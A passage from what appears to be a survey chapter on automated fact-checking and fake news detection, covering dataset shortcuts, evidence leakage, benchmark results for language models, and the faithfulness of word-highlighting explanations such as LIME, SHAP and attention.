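In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the transformer BERT on the claims alone. It was 61.7% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and about 8 points behind the leading system that used evidence. BERT did this well mainly because of how annotators had written the false claims. They often negated a true claim to make it false, so about 83% of the training claims containing "did not" had the label "refuted".

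The researchers then built a test set in which this shortcut could not work. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair about a contrary fact, and then tested all four combinations. One example concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| | Evidence: he is an English actor | Evidence: he is an American actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim: he is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: he is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

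In the new test set, every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a program that ignored the evidence would be right half the time. The leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on this set, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Giving less weight in training to phrases that hint at the label raised BERT's accuracy only to 61.6%.

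Some of the new evidence is untrue, since Roth really is English. BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it may have failed because it relied on facts it learned there, rather than because it relied on the wording of the claims. Schuster and colleagues think wording mattered more. A different model, which saw only the claims, was 57.3% accurate when it started with word vectors from general text, and still 54.1% accurate when it started with random ones.

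In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) found that BERT did worse at classifying political claims when it was given both the claim and search results than when it was given the search results alone. They used 13,581 claims that PolitiFact had graded on its six-point scale, along with the top ten Google results for each. BERT's macro F1 score was 0.282 with the claims alone, 0.359 with the search results alone, and 0.292 with both.

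A program that receives only search results cannot tell which claim it is checking. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same results, and the program must then get one of them wrong. Yet the results clearly contained some information about the verdicts.

Much of that information probably came from other fact-checks. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines MultiFC, the collection from which Hansen and colleagues drew their claims. MultiFC already excluded search results from the website that originally checked each claim, but other fact-checkers often cover the same claim, and sites such as Pinterest repeat their conclusions. At least 69.7% of the 16,244 false or misleading claims had search results that leaked a verdict in this way.

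Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on the search results for PolitiFact claims. It predicted the right PolitiFact rating for 59% of the claims whose search results gave away a fact-checker's verdict, and for 23% of the rest. A system like this would be useful for spotting a rumour that somebody has already debunked, but we can learn little from this test about how it would handle a new one.

### When counter-evidence does not exist

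Removing the leaks exposes a harder problem, which is that nobody may have published evidence against a false claim. In 2020, a false claim circulated that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Journalists would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had any reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers had to trace the claim to its origin, a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

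Glockner and colleagues looked at how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 false or misleading claims. They set aside 25 that needed other skills, such as recognising a manipulated image.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Showed that its source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted it directly | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
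| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 |

Only 20 of the 75 claims fit the standard pipeline, in which a program searches for documents that contradict the claim. For 49 of them, the fact-checkers had to know what the claim was based on. A document about squalene doesn't mention half a million dead sharks, so a program has no basis for treating the document as relevant until it has traced the claim to its assumption about squalene.

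This is a strong objection to programs that search only for text similar to the claim. It's weaker against a program that can run many searches and first look for the claim's origin, as a fact-checker would. A language model seems capable of this, although the original post may be deleted, private or on a platform the program can't search.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

AVeriTeC's designers tried to avoid both leaks and insufficient evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, in which the winner scored 63%. The 2025 winner scored 33%.

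The systems had not become worse, but the 2025 organisers used newer claims and a different measure of evidence, and they limited each system to a single graphics card and one minute per claim. A correct verdict earns a point only if the system also retrieved adequate evidence. To judge this, the organisers split the annotators' evidence into separate facts and require the system's evidence to cover more than half of them.

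This rule can penalise a system for finding different evidence that is just as convincing, so volunteers read 198 samples of retrieved evidence and reached their own verdicts. The system's verdict matched theirs for 80% of the claims they judged supported and 77% of those they judged refuted. When they found the evidence conflicting, it matched only 6% of the time, and the system had usually labelled the claim refuted.

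*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims without the evidence requirement. The language model GPT-4o was 53.2% accurate on its own and 72.4% accurate inside a verification pipeline called InFact. However, 61% of these claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on its own and within 12 points of InFact.

Many people now check claims by asking a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to rate more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without outside evidence, standard models had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reasoned at length before answering scored only slightly higher. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35,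 but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a web page.

The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to as much as 0.90. They conclude that models are limited mainly by access to good information, and much less by how they reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the top six results for 98% of the claims. A model could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict.

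The same problem affects the web search results. The two GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, even without the summaries. Users should want this from a chatbot when a fact-check exists, but it makes the scores too high as a measure of how well the models can check a new claim.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much more capable. Better models would probably score higher, but they would also be better at finding the published verdict. The competitions have since moved on to harder material, with *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) covering claims that combine text and pictures.

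### Whether verdicts follow the evidence

When a language model gives a correct verdict and cites a document, the verdict may still come from facts it memorised in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a set of sentences, and the model gave a verdict and cited the sentences behind it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, doing this four times and each time removing the sentences the model had just cited.

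After $r$ deletions, the model keeps a share $g_r = a_r / a_0$ of its accuracy, where $a_0$ is its accuracy before any deletions and $a_r$ is its accuracy after them. A model that depended on the evidence would switch to "not enough information" once the evidence was gone. Because every claim in the test was either supported or refuted, that answer would count as wrong, and $g_r$ would fall to about zero. The table gives results on FEVER.

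| Model | Accuracy at the start | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with and without evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The early figures need some caution because other sentences that support the same verdict may remain after the first deletion. Such sentences can hardly explain why the fourth model kept 89% of its accuracy after four deletions.

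Deng and colleagues blame memorised facts, but there are at least two other possible causes. The fourth model's training data had no claims labelled "not enough information", so it never learned to abstain. It may also have used the wording of the claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model given only the claims could distinguish FEVER's supported claims from its refuted ones with 79% accuracy, not far below the 86% that the fourth model retained. Whatever the cause, most of the fourth model's verdicts did not depend on the sentences it cited.

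The last row shows that training can largely fix this. The researchers gave the model each training claim both with and without its evidence, and taught it to abstain when the evidence was missing. The model still did well on FEVER, but its accuracy on a set of claims about climate change was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from memorised facts that happened to be right.

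Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for memorised facts more directly. They had Qwen3-14B classify claims from AVeriTeC without evidence, first as written and then with the names of people, places and organisations hidden. The model correctly labelled 42% of the true claims when the names were visible, including one that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. That share fell to 13% when the names were hidden. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, because the model labelled nearly everything false and most of the claims were false.

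Hiding the names also removes much of a claim's content, so some drop is natural. As a control, Lu and Setiawan ran the test on GPT-2, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all the events. GPT-2 recognized more of the true claims when the names were hidden. This is a weak control because GPT-2 was very inaccurate to begin with, but the result fits the view that Qwen was recalling what had happened.

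Testing on recent claims reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) finds that models could often check claims from memory even when the claims were published after the models' training had ended, because a new claim may concern an old law or a historical event.

Other experiments changed the evidence without deleting it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a language model write documents that supported a claim, refuted it or stayed neutral, and used these to search for real evidence. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each approach, yet the final verdicts were stable. The stable verdicts alone don't show whether the different sets of evidence contained the same facts, which would be reassuring, or the model made little use of any of them, which would be worrying.

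Even a program that uses the evidence can mishandle it. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims with a fairly small model, first using small collections in which the right evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly reported that there was too little information to judge 34 claims that had a clear answer. For 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence that the annotators considered necessary. The model gave no verdict on 15 of these, and the system's rules overrode the model's verdict on the other 18.

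One of the 18 was a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and wrote that this sentence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Accuracy also depended on finding the evidence. When the researchers replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the program search more did not restore it. They had used the same claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims.

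### Breaking news

A false story does most of its harm soon after publication, when the least evidence about it is available. Benchmarks tend to obscure this problem by including documents published later. Akhtar and colleagues state that the evidence in AVeriTeC had to be available before the claim. However, Lu and Setiawan tried to recover the publication dates and found that 419 of the 2,232 answers they could date reliably (19%) came from pages published after the claim.

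They then had Qwen3-14B judge the claims twice, once with all the evidence and once with only the evidence they could date to before the claim.

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With no evidence datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

With no evidence for any claim, the model was 75.3% accurate. Evidence raised this by about 9 points, but removing the later and undated pages eliminated roughly two thirds of that gain. Hindsight doesn't account for all of the loss, since many pages had no recoverable date and some may well have been old enough to keep. In the second row, which avoids part of this problem, the benefit of hindsight is no more than about 3 points.

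A lack of independent reports is some evidence that a story is false, but its strength depends on when the search is done. Suppose that after a week, a search would find independent reports of 90% of true events and 5% of false ones. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the story is false by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. After only an hour, when 20% of true events have independent reports, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A program that treated a lack of reports as proof that a story is false would therefore wrongly flag many genuine scoops.

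Abstaining is safer but gives a platform little help in the first hours, and some developers want a verdict anyway. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) describes a system that discards evidence it classifies as insufficient and relies instead on a language model's general knowledge and reasoning. Another part of the system looks for exaggerated or provocative wording. For a new event with no coverage, the system is therefore close to a content-only classifier.

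### Unreliable sources and half-truths

A search for evidence about a false story often returns other copies of the story. Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or misleading claims for which their software had found no leaked verdict in the search results, and read those results. For 40 of the claims, at least some results supported the claim, and in 35 of those cases the supporting pages were themselves misinformation.

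Developers can give more weight to sources with a good record. IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) describes Veracity, a public tool from a team in Montreal. The Canadian Senate has added the tool to its resources for senators. Veracity first queries a language model's memory, then consults web sources and weights them by credibility. It returns a score from 0% to 100% with an explanation and a list of sources.

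The credibility ratings are fixed and come from earlier research. In demonstrations, Reddit appeared among the sources. In a French test, Wikipedia was rated the most credible source, which the project's co-leader thought made little sense for the claim being checked. Repeating the test in English returned sources that were missing from the French results.

Weighting sources this way uses the same publisher ratings that cause problems as training labels, but they do less harm here. A poor rating reduces how much a site's report counts as evidence, but a true story from that site can still score well if better sources confirm it. The risk of scoring a true story too low is greatest when a little-known outlet is the first or only one to report it.

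A true but misleading statement is a different problem, because searching for the claim will confirm it. To catch the misleading claim about *The Lancet* and vaccines, a program has to look for the retraction, which the claim doesn't mention. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. These made up only 1.7% of the test set, so a system lost almost nothing by never using the label, and some never used it. Such claims may be much more common in ordinary political news than in a collection where fact-checkers refuted 72% of the items.

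### What evidence adds to a content-only classifier

Evidence-based verification removes the objection that identical texts must get identical verdicts. In the rate-rise hoax, a program that finds the bank's April announcement can label the copied sentence false. It can also accept an accurate report from a disreputable site, or reject an invented one written in perfect news-agency style. A publisher contesting a verdict has a specific claim and a specific document to argue about.

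The limit returns one level up. Two stories with the same text and the same retrieved documents still get the same verdict, apart from random variation, even if one is true and the other false. Let $e$ stand for the retrieved documents and $q(x,e)$ for the probability that a story with text $x$ and documents $e$ is false. The lowest possible error rate can only fall or stay the same when a program receives $e$ as well as $x$:

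$$\sum_{x,e} P(x,e)\,\min\{q(x,e),\,1-q(x,e)\} \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\,\min\{q(x),\,1-q(x)\}$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal if the documents never change which verdict is more likely to be right. That can happen in the first hour of a breaking story, or when every page the program finds is a copy of the hoax. The inequality describes the best possible use of the evidence, but actual programs can do worse with more information, as BERT did when Hansen and colleagues gave it the claim along with the search results.

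## Explanations that point to words

When an evidence-based system rejects a claim, a reader can open the document it cites and dispute it. A content-only classifier has no such document to cite, so developers usually explain its output by highlighting words in the article. The highlights come from feature attribution, which assigns each word a share of the score.

### Dividing a score among words

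In an invented example, a local website correctly reports that the city council has voted to close its main library. The page also has two clips and a photo credit, so its text contains "video" twice and "featured", "image" and "said" once each. The classifier is a logistic regression that uses only five words and has a constant of −1.4.

| Word | Weight | Count | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
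| video | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| featured | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| image | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| said | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| not | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In a linear model, a word's contribution is its weight times its value, which here is its count. The contributions and the constant add up to 1.4, which gives a 0.80 probability of "fake". The program therefore flags a true report as fake and highlights "video", "featured" and "image", which are similar to the words Verma found in the ISOT audit.

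Suppose somebody edits the main sentence to read that the council voted *not* to close the library. The total rises to 1.45 and the probability to 0.81. The edit makes a true report false, but the score barely changes and the highlights stay the same.

Most classifiers aren't linear, so they have no single weight per word to display. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, get around this with a method called LIME, which approximates the classifier with a small linear model that only has to work for texts similar to the article. The program makes many copies of the article, deletes random words from each and records the classifier's score for every copy. In the library example, a copy without "video" scores 0.40, one without "image" scores 0.69 and one without "said" scores 0.85. LIME then chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises

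$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate from the words that remain, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that differ little from the original article $x$. To keep the explanation short, LIME lets $g$ use only a few words, say ten. The weights of those words become the highlights.

The approximation can fail even on texts close to the article. If a transformer responds to "not" only when it comes after "voted", no single weight for "not" can describe that behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copies and giving users the result along with the explanation.

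SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the score. The share of word $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

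$F$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any subset without word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score the model would give on average if only the words in $S$ were known. The bracketed term is the change in score when word $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights the subsets so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the words could be added.

Suppose a model's average score is 0.2, and it rises to 0.3 with "secret" alone, 0.4 with "cure" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "secret" first raises the score by 0.1, and adding it after "cure" raises it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "cure". The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

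Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. One is that the shares add up exactly in this way. Another is that a word's share can't fall if the model changes so that the word makes at least as much difference as before in every combination. An article with 30 different words has more than a billion subsets of those words, so programs have to estimate the values from a sample of them.

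For a linear model whose words are treated as independent, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

where $E[x_i]$ is the word's average value in a reference collection. If "video" occurs 0.5 times in the average article, its share of the library story's score is 0.9 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.35. The result for "said" is stranger. Its weight points towards "real", but if the average article contains it three times, its share is −0.3 × (1 − 3) = 0.6 towards "fake". The article loses credit for having too little of a word that agency reporters use a lot. A word that is missing from the article altogether can contribute in the same way, and then there is nothing on the page to highlight. Programs that only mask the words present leave such contributions out.

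### Attention and reader comments

Many neural networks compute attention weights, which set how much each word or sentence contributes to a combined vector. Developers can display these weights with almost no extra work, and several fake news detectors use them as explanations.

*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that takes in an article and the comments people posted about it on Twitter. The detector encodes each sentence and each comment as a vector, compares every sentence with every comment, and uses the comparisons to give each one an attention weight. The sentences and comments with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The detector was 90.4% accurate on 415 political stories and 80.8% accurate on 5,816 celebrity stories, better than seven earlier systems.

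One story claimed that the Obama administration had granted American citizenship to 2,500 Iranians during the nuclear negotiations. The top-ranked comment objected that a president has no power to grant citizenship and that it would take an act of Congress. Unlike the words "video" and "image", this comment gives readers a checkable reason to doubt the story.

The reason came from a commenter, though, and it's not clear how much the detector relied on it. The weights of all the comments on a story add up to 1, and this comment's weight was 0.0160. A meaningless fragment, "Walkaway from their", had a weight of 0.0080, more than some complete sentences. The method also works only after people have commented on a story, and Shu and colleagues kept only stories with at least three comments.

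To evaluate the explanations, the researchers showed crowd workers two lists of comments for each of 50 fake stories, one from dEFEND and one from an older system. Workers preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 votes. The researchers also compared dEFEND's ranking of sentences with that of ClaimBuster, a program that scores how much a sentence deserves checking. Neither test measured whether the top-ranked sentences and comments had produced the verdict.

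### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. The votes for dEFEND's comments measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions with them, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model used. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. They would keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests, because people who could tell whether an explanation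 was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

The usual test deletes words. Let $R$ be the highlighted words, $x \setminus R$ the article without them, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

If the highlights are faithful, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should leave it about the same. The highlights in the library example pass both tests easily. Deleting "video", "featured" and "image" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.15, a comprehensiveness of 0.65. Keeping only those three words raises it from 0.80 to 0.85, a sufficiency of -0.05.

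*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, uses these two measures and also compares explanations with passages that human annotators marked. Agreement with the annotators again measures plausibility, since a model may have used something the annotators would never mark.

A known weakness of deletion tests is that removing an article's ten most important words leaves text unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the text is odd. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds softer versions, which mask parts of the input at random with probabilities based on the importance scores. The attribution methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests them on models that should have learned no preference for particular words or positions, and finds that the methods still favor some.

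Nobody has settled on one correct test of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that aren't equivalent, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this kind of difficulty, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

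### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, but they may not explain its output faithfully. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

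Attention agreed only weakly with a measure based on the model's gradients. On most of their classification datasets, the rank correlation between the two was between about 0.35 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was far lower on one collection of newsgroup posts. The researchers could also change the attention weights drastically without changing the output. In a negative film review, the network put a high weight on "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the output stayed at 0.01.

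This is probably because the vector at "was" in these networks already contains information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement in simpler networks that don't mix information from neighbouring words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, after training, and had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

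Researchers trained new networks to imitate the original networks' outputs while using attention weights as different as possible. The new networks found alternative weights, but less extreme ones. The researchers then used each set of weights to guide a much simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore seem to contain real information about which words matter, although on one medical dataset the two sets did equally well.

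They also tried giving every word the same attention weight. On two datasets for sorting news and newsgroup posts by topic, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. Learned attention can hardly explain the performance of a network that does almost as well without it. Developers of fake news detectors could run the same check in an afternoon.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful word importances when other methods exist for that purpose. This seems a fair challenge to dEFEND, which is also a recurrent network with attention. Its attention weights may well be informative, but they need testing like any others. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the wider dispute unlikely to end soon.

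### A comparison on fake news classifiers

In their March 2026 comparison, *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski applied deletion tests to two neural networks trained on ISOT. One was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the other was a CNN, which responds to short runs of neighbouring words.

They compared SHAP and LIME with Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from an empty text to the article and averages the score's sensitivity to each word over those steps. In the table, "average drop" is the mean fall in the score as the top-ranked words are removed one by one, and "words to flip" is the number of those words that must be removed before the verdict changes.

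| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average drop | Words to flip | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.3 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.4 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
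| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and Integrated Gradients on the CNN. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every model and advise against comparing scores between the two networks. They also warn that replacing words with blanks produces unnatural texts, especially for the LSTM, so the scores are more useful for ranking methods than as absolute measures.

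The LSTM rows are hard to interpret for other reasons. Deleting the top words lowers the score by less than 0.1, but the average drop along the way is above 0.4. Both can be true only if the two columns cover different numbers of words, or if the score fell and then recovered. The definition of $f$ may be part of the problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines comprehensiveness using the score of the originally predicted class. Siwek and colleagues define $f$ as the probability of the positive class, which they label "true". If they used this definition for fake articles too, deleting faithfully highlighted words from those articles would raise the score, and the resulting negative drops would cancel out some of the positive ones.

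Removing about five words was enough to reverse the CNN's classification, even though articles in the collection average over 400 words. Those five words probably did not usually determine whether the article was true.

One of the researchers' examples is a Reuters list of Donald Trump's tweets, which ISOT labels real even though it includes the notice that Reuters "has not edited the statements or confirmed their accuracy". The agency's name was still in the text, so the networks could use the easiest shortcut in the collection. A method that scores high in this comparison has found the words that a network relied on, and one of those words may be "reuters".

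### What developers and readers can learn

Highlighted words can help a developer discover that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. But the words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

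People with no training in machine learning could use the highlights to improve the classifier. Crowd workers marked the words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, it did much better on the new pages.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

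In all these cases, people learned something about the classifier. The highlights on "video", "featured" and "image" are also faithful to the classifier, but they give a reader no reason to think the library story is false and, if anything, are a reason to ignore the flag.

More plausible highlights don't help either. If the classifier had marked "shocking" and "outrageous", many readers would find the flag convincing because they associate such words with fake news. Even if the association is real and readers are right to consider it, the score already includes it, so the highlights only show which indicator the program used.

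Highlighting can sometimes help a reader spot an error, such as a mistake in a report's own arithmetic or a claim that contradicts something the reader already knows. But the reader still does the checking, and the program has at most directed them to the right sentence. To support its verdict, the program would need an explanation based on evidence.

### Testing a suspected shortcut

A highlight on "video" suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since the attribution method may be wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated way to propose shortcuts and then test whether a classifier relies on them. Their procedure has four stages:

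1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example whether a text contains "never".
2. The program runs these rules on the labelled data and keeps those that are associated with a label in two separate halves of it.
3. For each remaining rule, it checks whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on texts where the pattern is present but the label is wrong. If so, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a different model checks the rewriting. A clear fall in the probability of the associated label means that the classifier was using the pattern.
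4. The developer uses the confirmed rules to build balanced groups of examples and retrains the classifier, or part of it, on them.

The third stage matters because a pattern in the data isn't always a pattern the model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though this pattern was very strongly associated with its label.

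Retraining raised BERT's accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to defeat one of these shortcuts. In toxic comment detection, it raised accuracy on the group of comments where BERT did worst from 59% to about 72%, without anyone having to label which groups of people each comment mentioned.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test UNMASK on fake news, but it should help with part of the problem. Replacing both uses of "video" with "footage" in the library story leaves every claim intact. If the classifier doesn't use "footage", the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40, which confirms that the classifier relies on "video" as a shortcut. A rule could also capture an opening dateline, a photo credit or an article's length.

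House style would be harder to capture with rules. Ravuru and Srivastava say that their rules can't express topic, style or hidden semantic patterns, and no short list of rules would cover the thousands of small habits that separate the publishers in ISOT. The edits are also imperfect, because rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern can change others. The researchers checked 100 edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

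UNMASK also tests only whether changing the style moves the score, which it shouldn't. Someone still has to change the facts, as Flores and Hao did with negation, and check whether the score responds.

### Classifiers that people can read

Another response is to avoid opaque models. *Explainable Tsetlin Machine framework for fake news detection with credibility score assessment* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2021) describes a classifier built from logical rules. Each rule is a list of words that must be present or absent, and the rules that match an article vote on whether it is fake. The system was 87.1% accurate on political stories and 84.2% on celebrity stories, close to BERT's 88% and 85%.

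The rules are easy to read, and they closely resemble the word lists from less readable classifiers. For political stories, the most common word in rules for "fake" was "trump", and in rules for "real" it was "congress". For celebrity stories, "source" and "insider" were signs of fake news. Rules for political stories also treated "domain" as a sign of fake news, perhaps because some of the collected pages were notices about expired web addresses.

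Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a single word doesn't decide a verdict, and that having "trump" in a rule doesn't mean the system labels every story about Trump fake. This is a fair defence of the system's accuracy, but a combination of such words is no more about the facts than each word is. The system also has 10,000 rules, which limits how much of it anyone can read.

In *XFake*, Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019) combine three components that they describe as self-explainable. The first analyses details such as the speaker and the context using 80 decision trees, the second highlights words through attention, and the third uses eight features such as the share of adjectives. On PolitiFact claims split evenly between true and false, the components were 67.1%, 67.3% and 53.2% accurate, respectively. The third was therefore barely better than guessing, though it still had a 28%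 weight in the final score.

In the example Yang and colleagues give, XFake gave a statement a 76% probability of being fake. It highlighted "invited" and "Russia" and reported that the shares of proper nouns, adjectives and other nouns pointed towards "fake". A user who studied these results and followed the paths through the trees could learn a good deal about how XFake works, but would still not know who had invited whom.

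Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test, and XFake's attention weights need the same tests as dEFEND's. A logistic regression passes these tests automatically because its weights are the whole model. But if its labels come from publishers, its weights will describe publishers. Readable weights make this problem easier to discover, but the developer needs different labels or inputs to fix it.

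## What an adequate explanation must contain

Suppose a platform hides the library story, the correct report that a classifier flagged because of the words "video", "featured" and "image". At least four people might want an explanation, and each would use it differently.

The publisher wants the story restored, so they need to know which statement the platform considers false and why. A reader has to decide whether the library is really closing, and will probably spend less than a minute on it. A fact-checker can't publish a probability of 0.80 as a finding, so they need enough detail to repeat the work. The developer wants to know whether the program will repeat the mistake, so they need the actual reason for the output, even if it was a bad one.

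The three highlighted words help only the developer. The four sets of needs can also conflict, since the full record a fact-checker wants is far too long for most readers.

### What fact-checkers asked for

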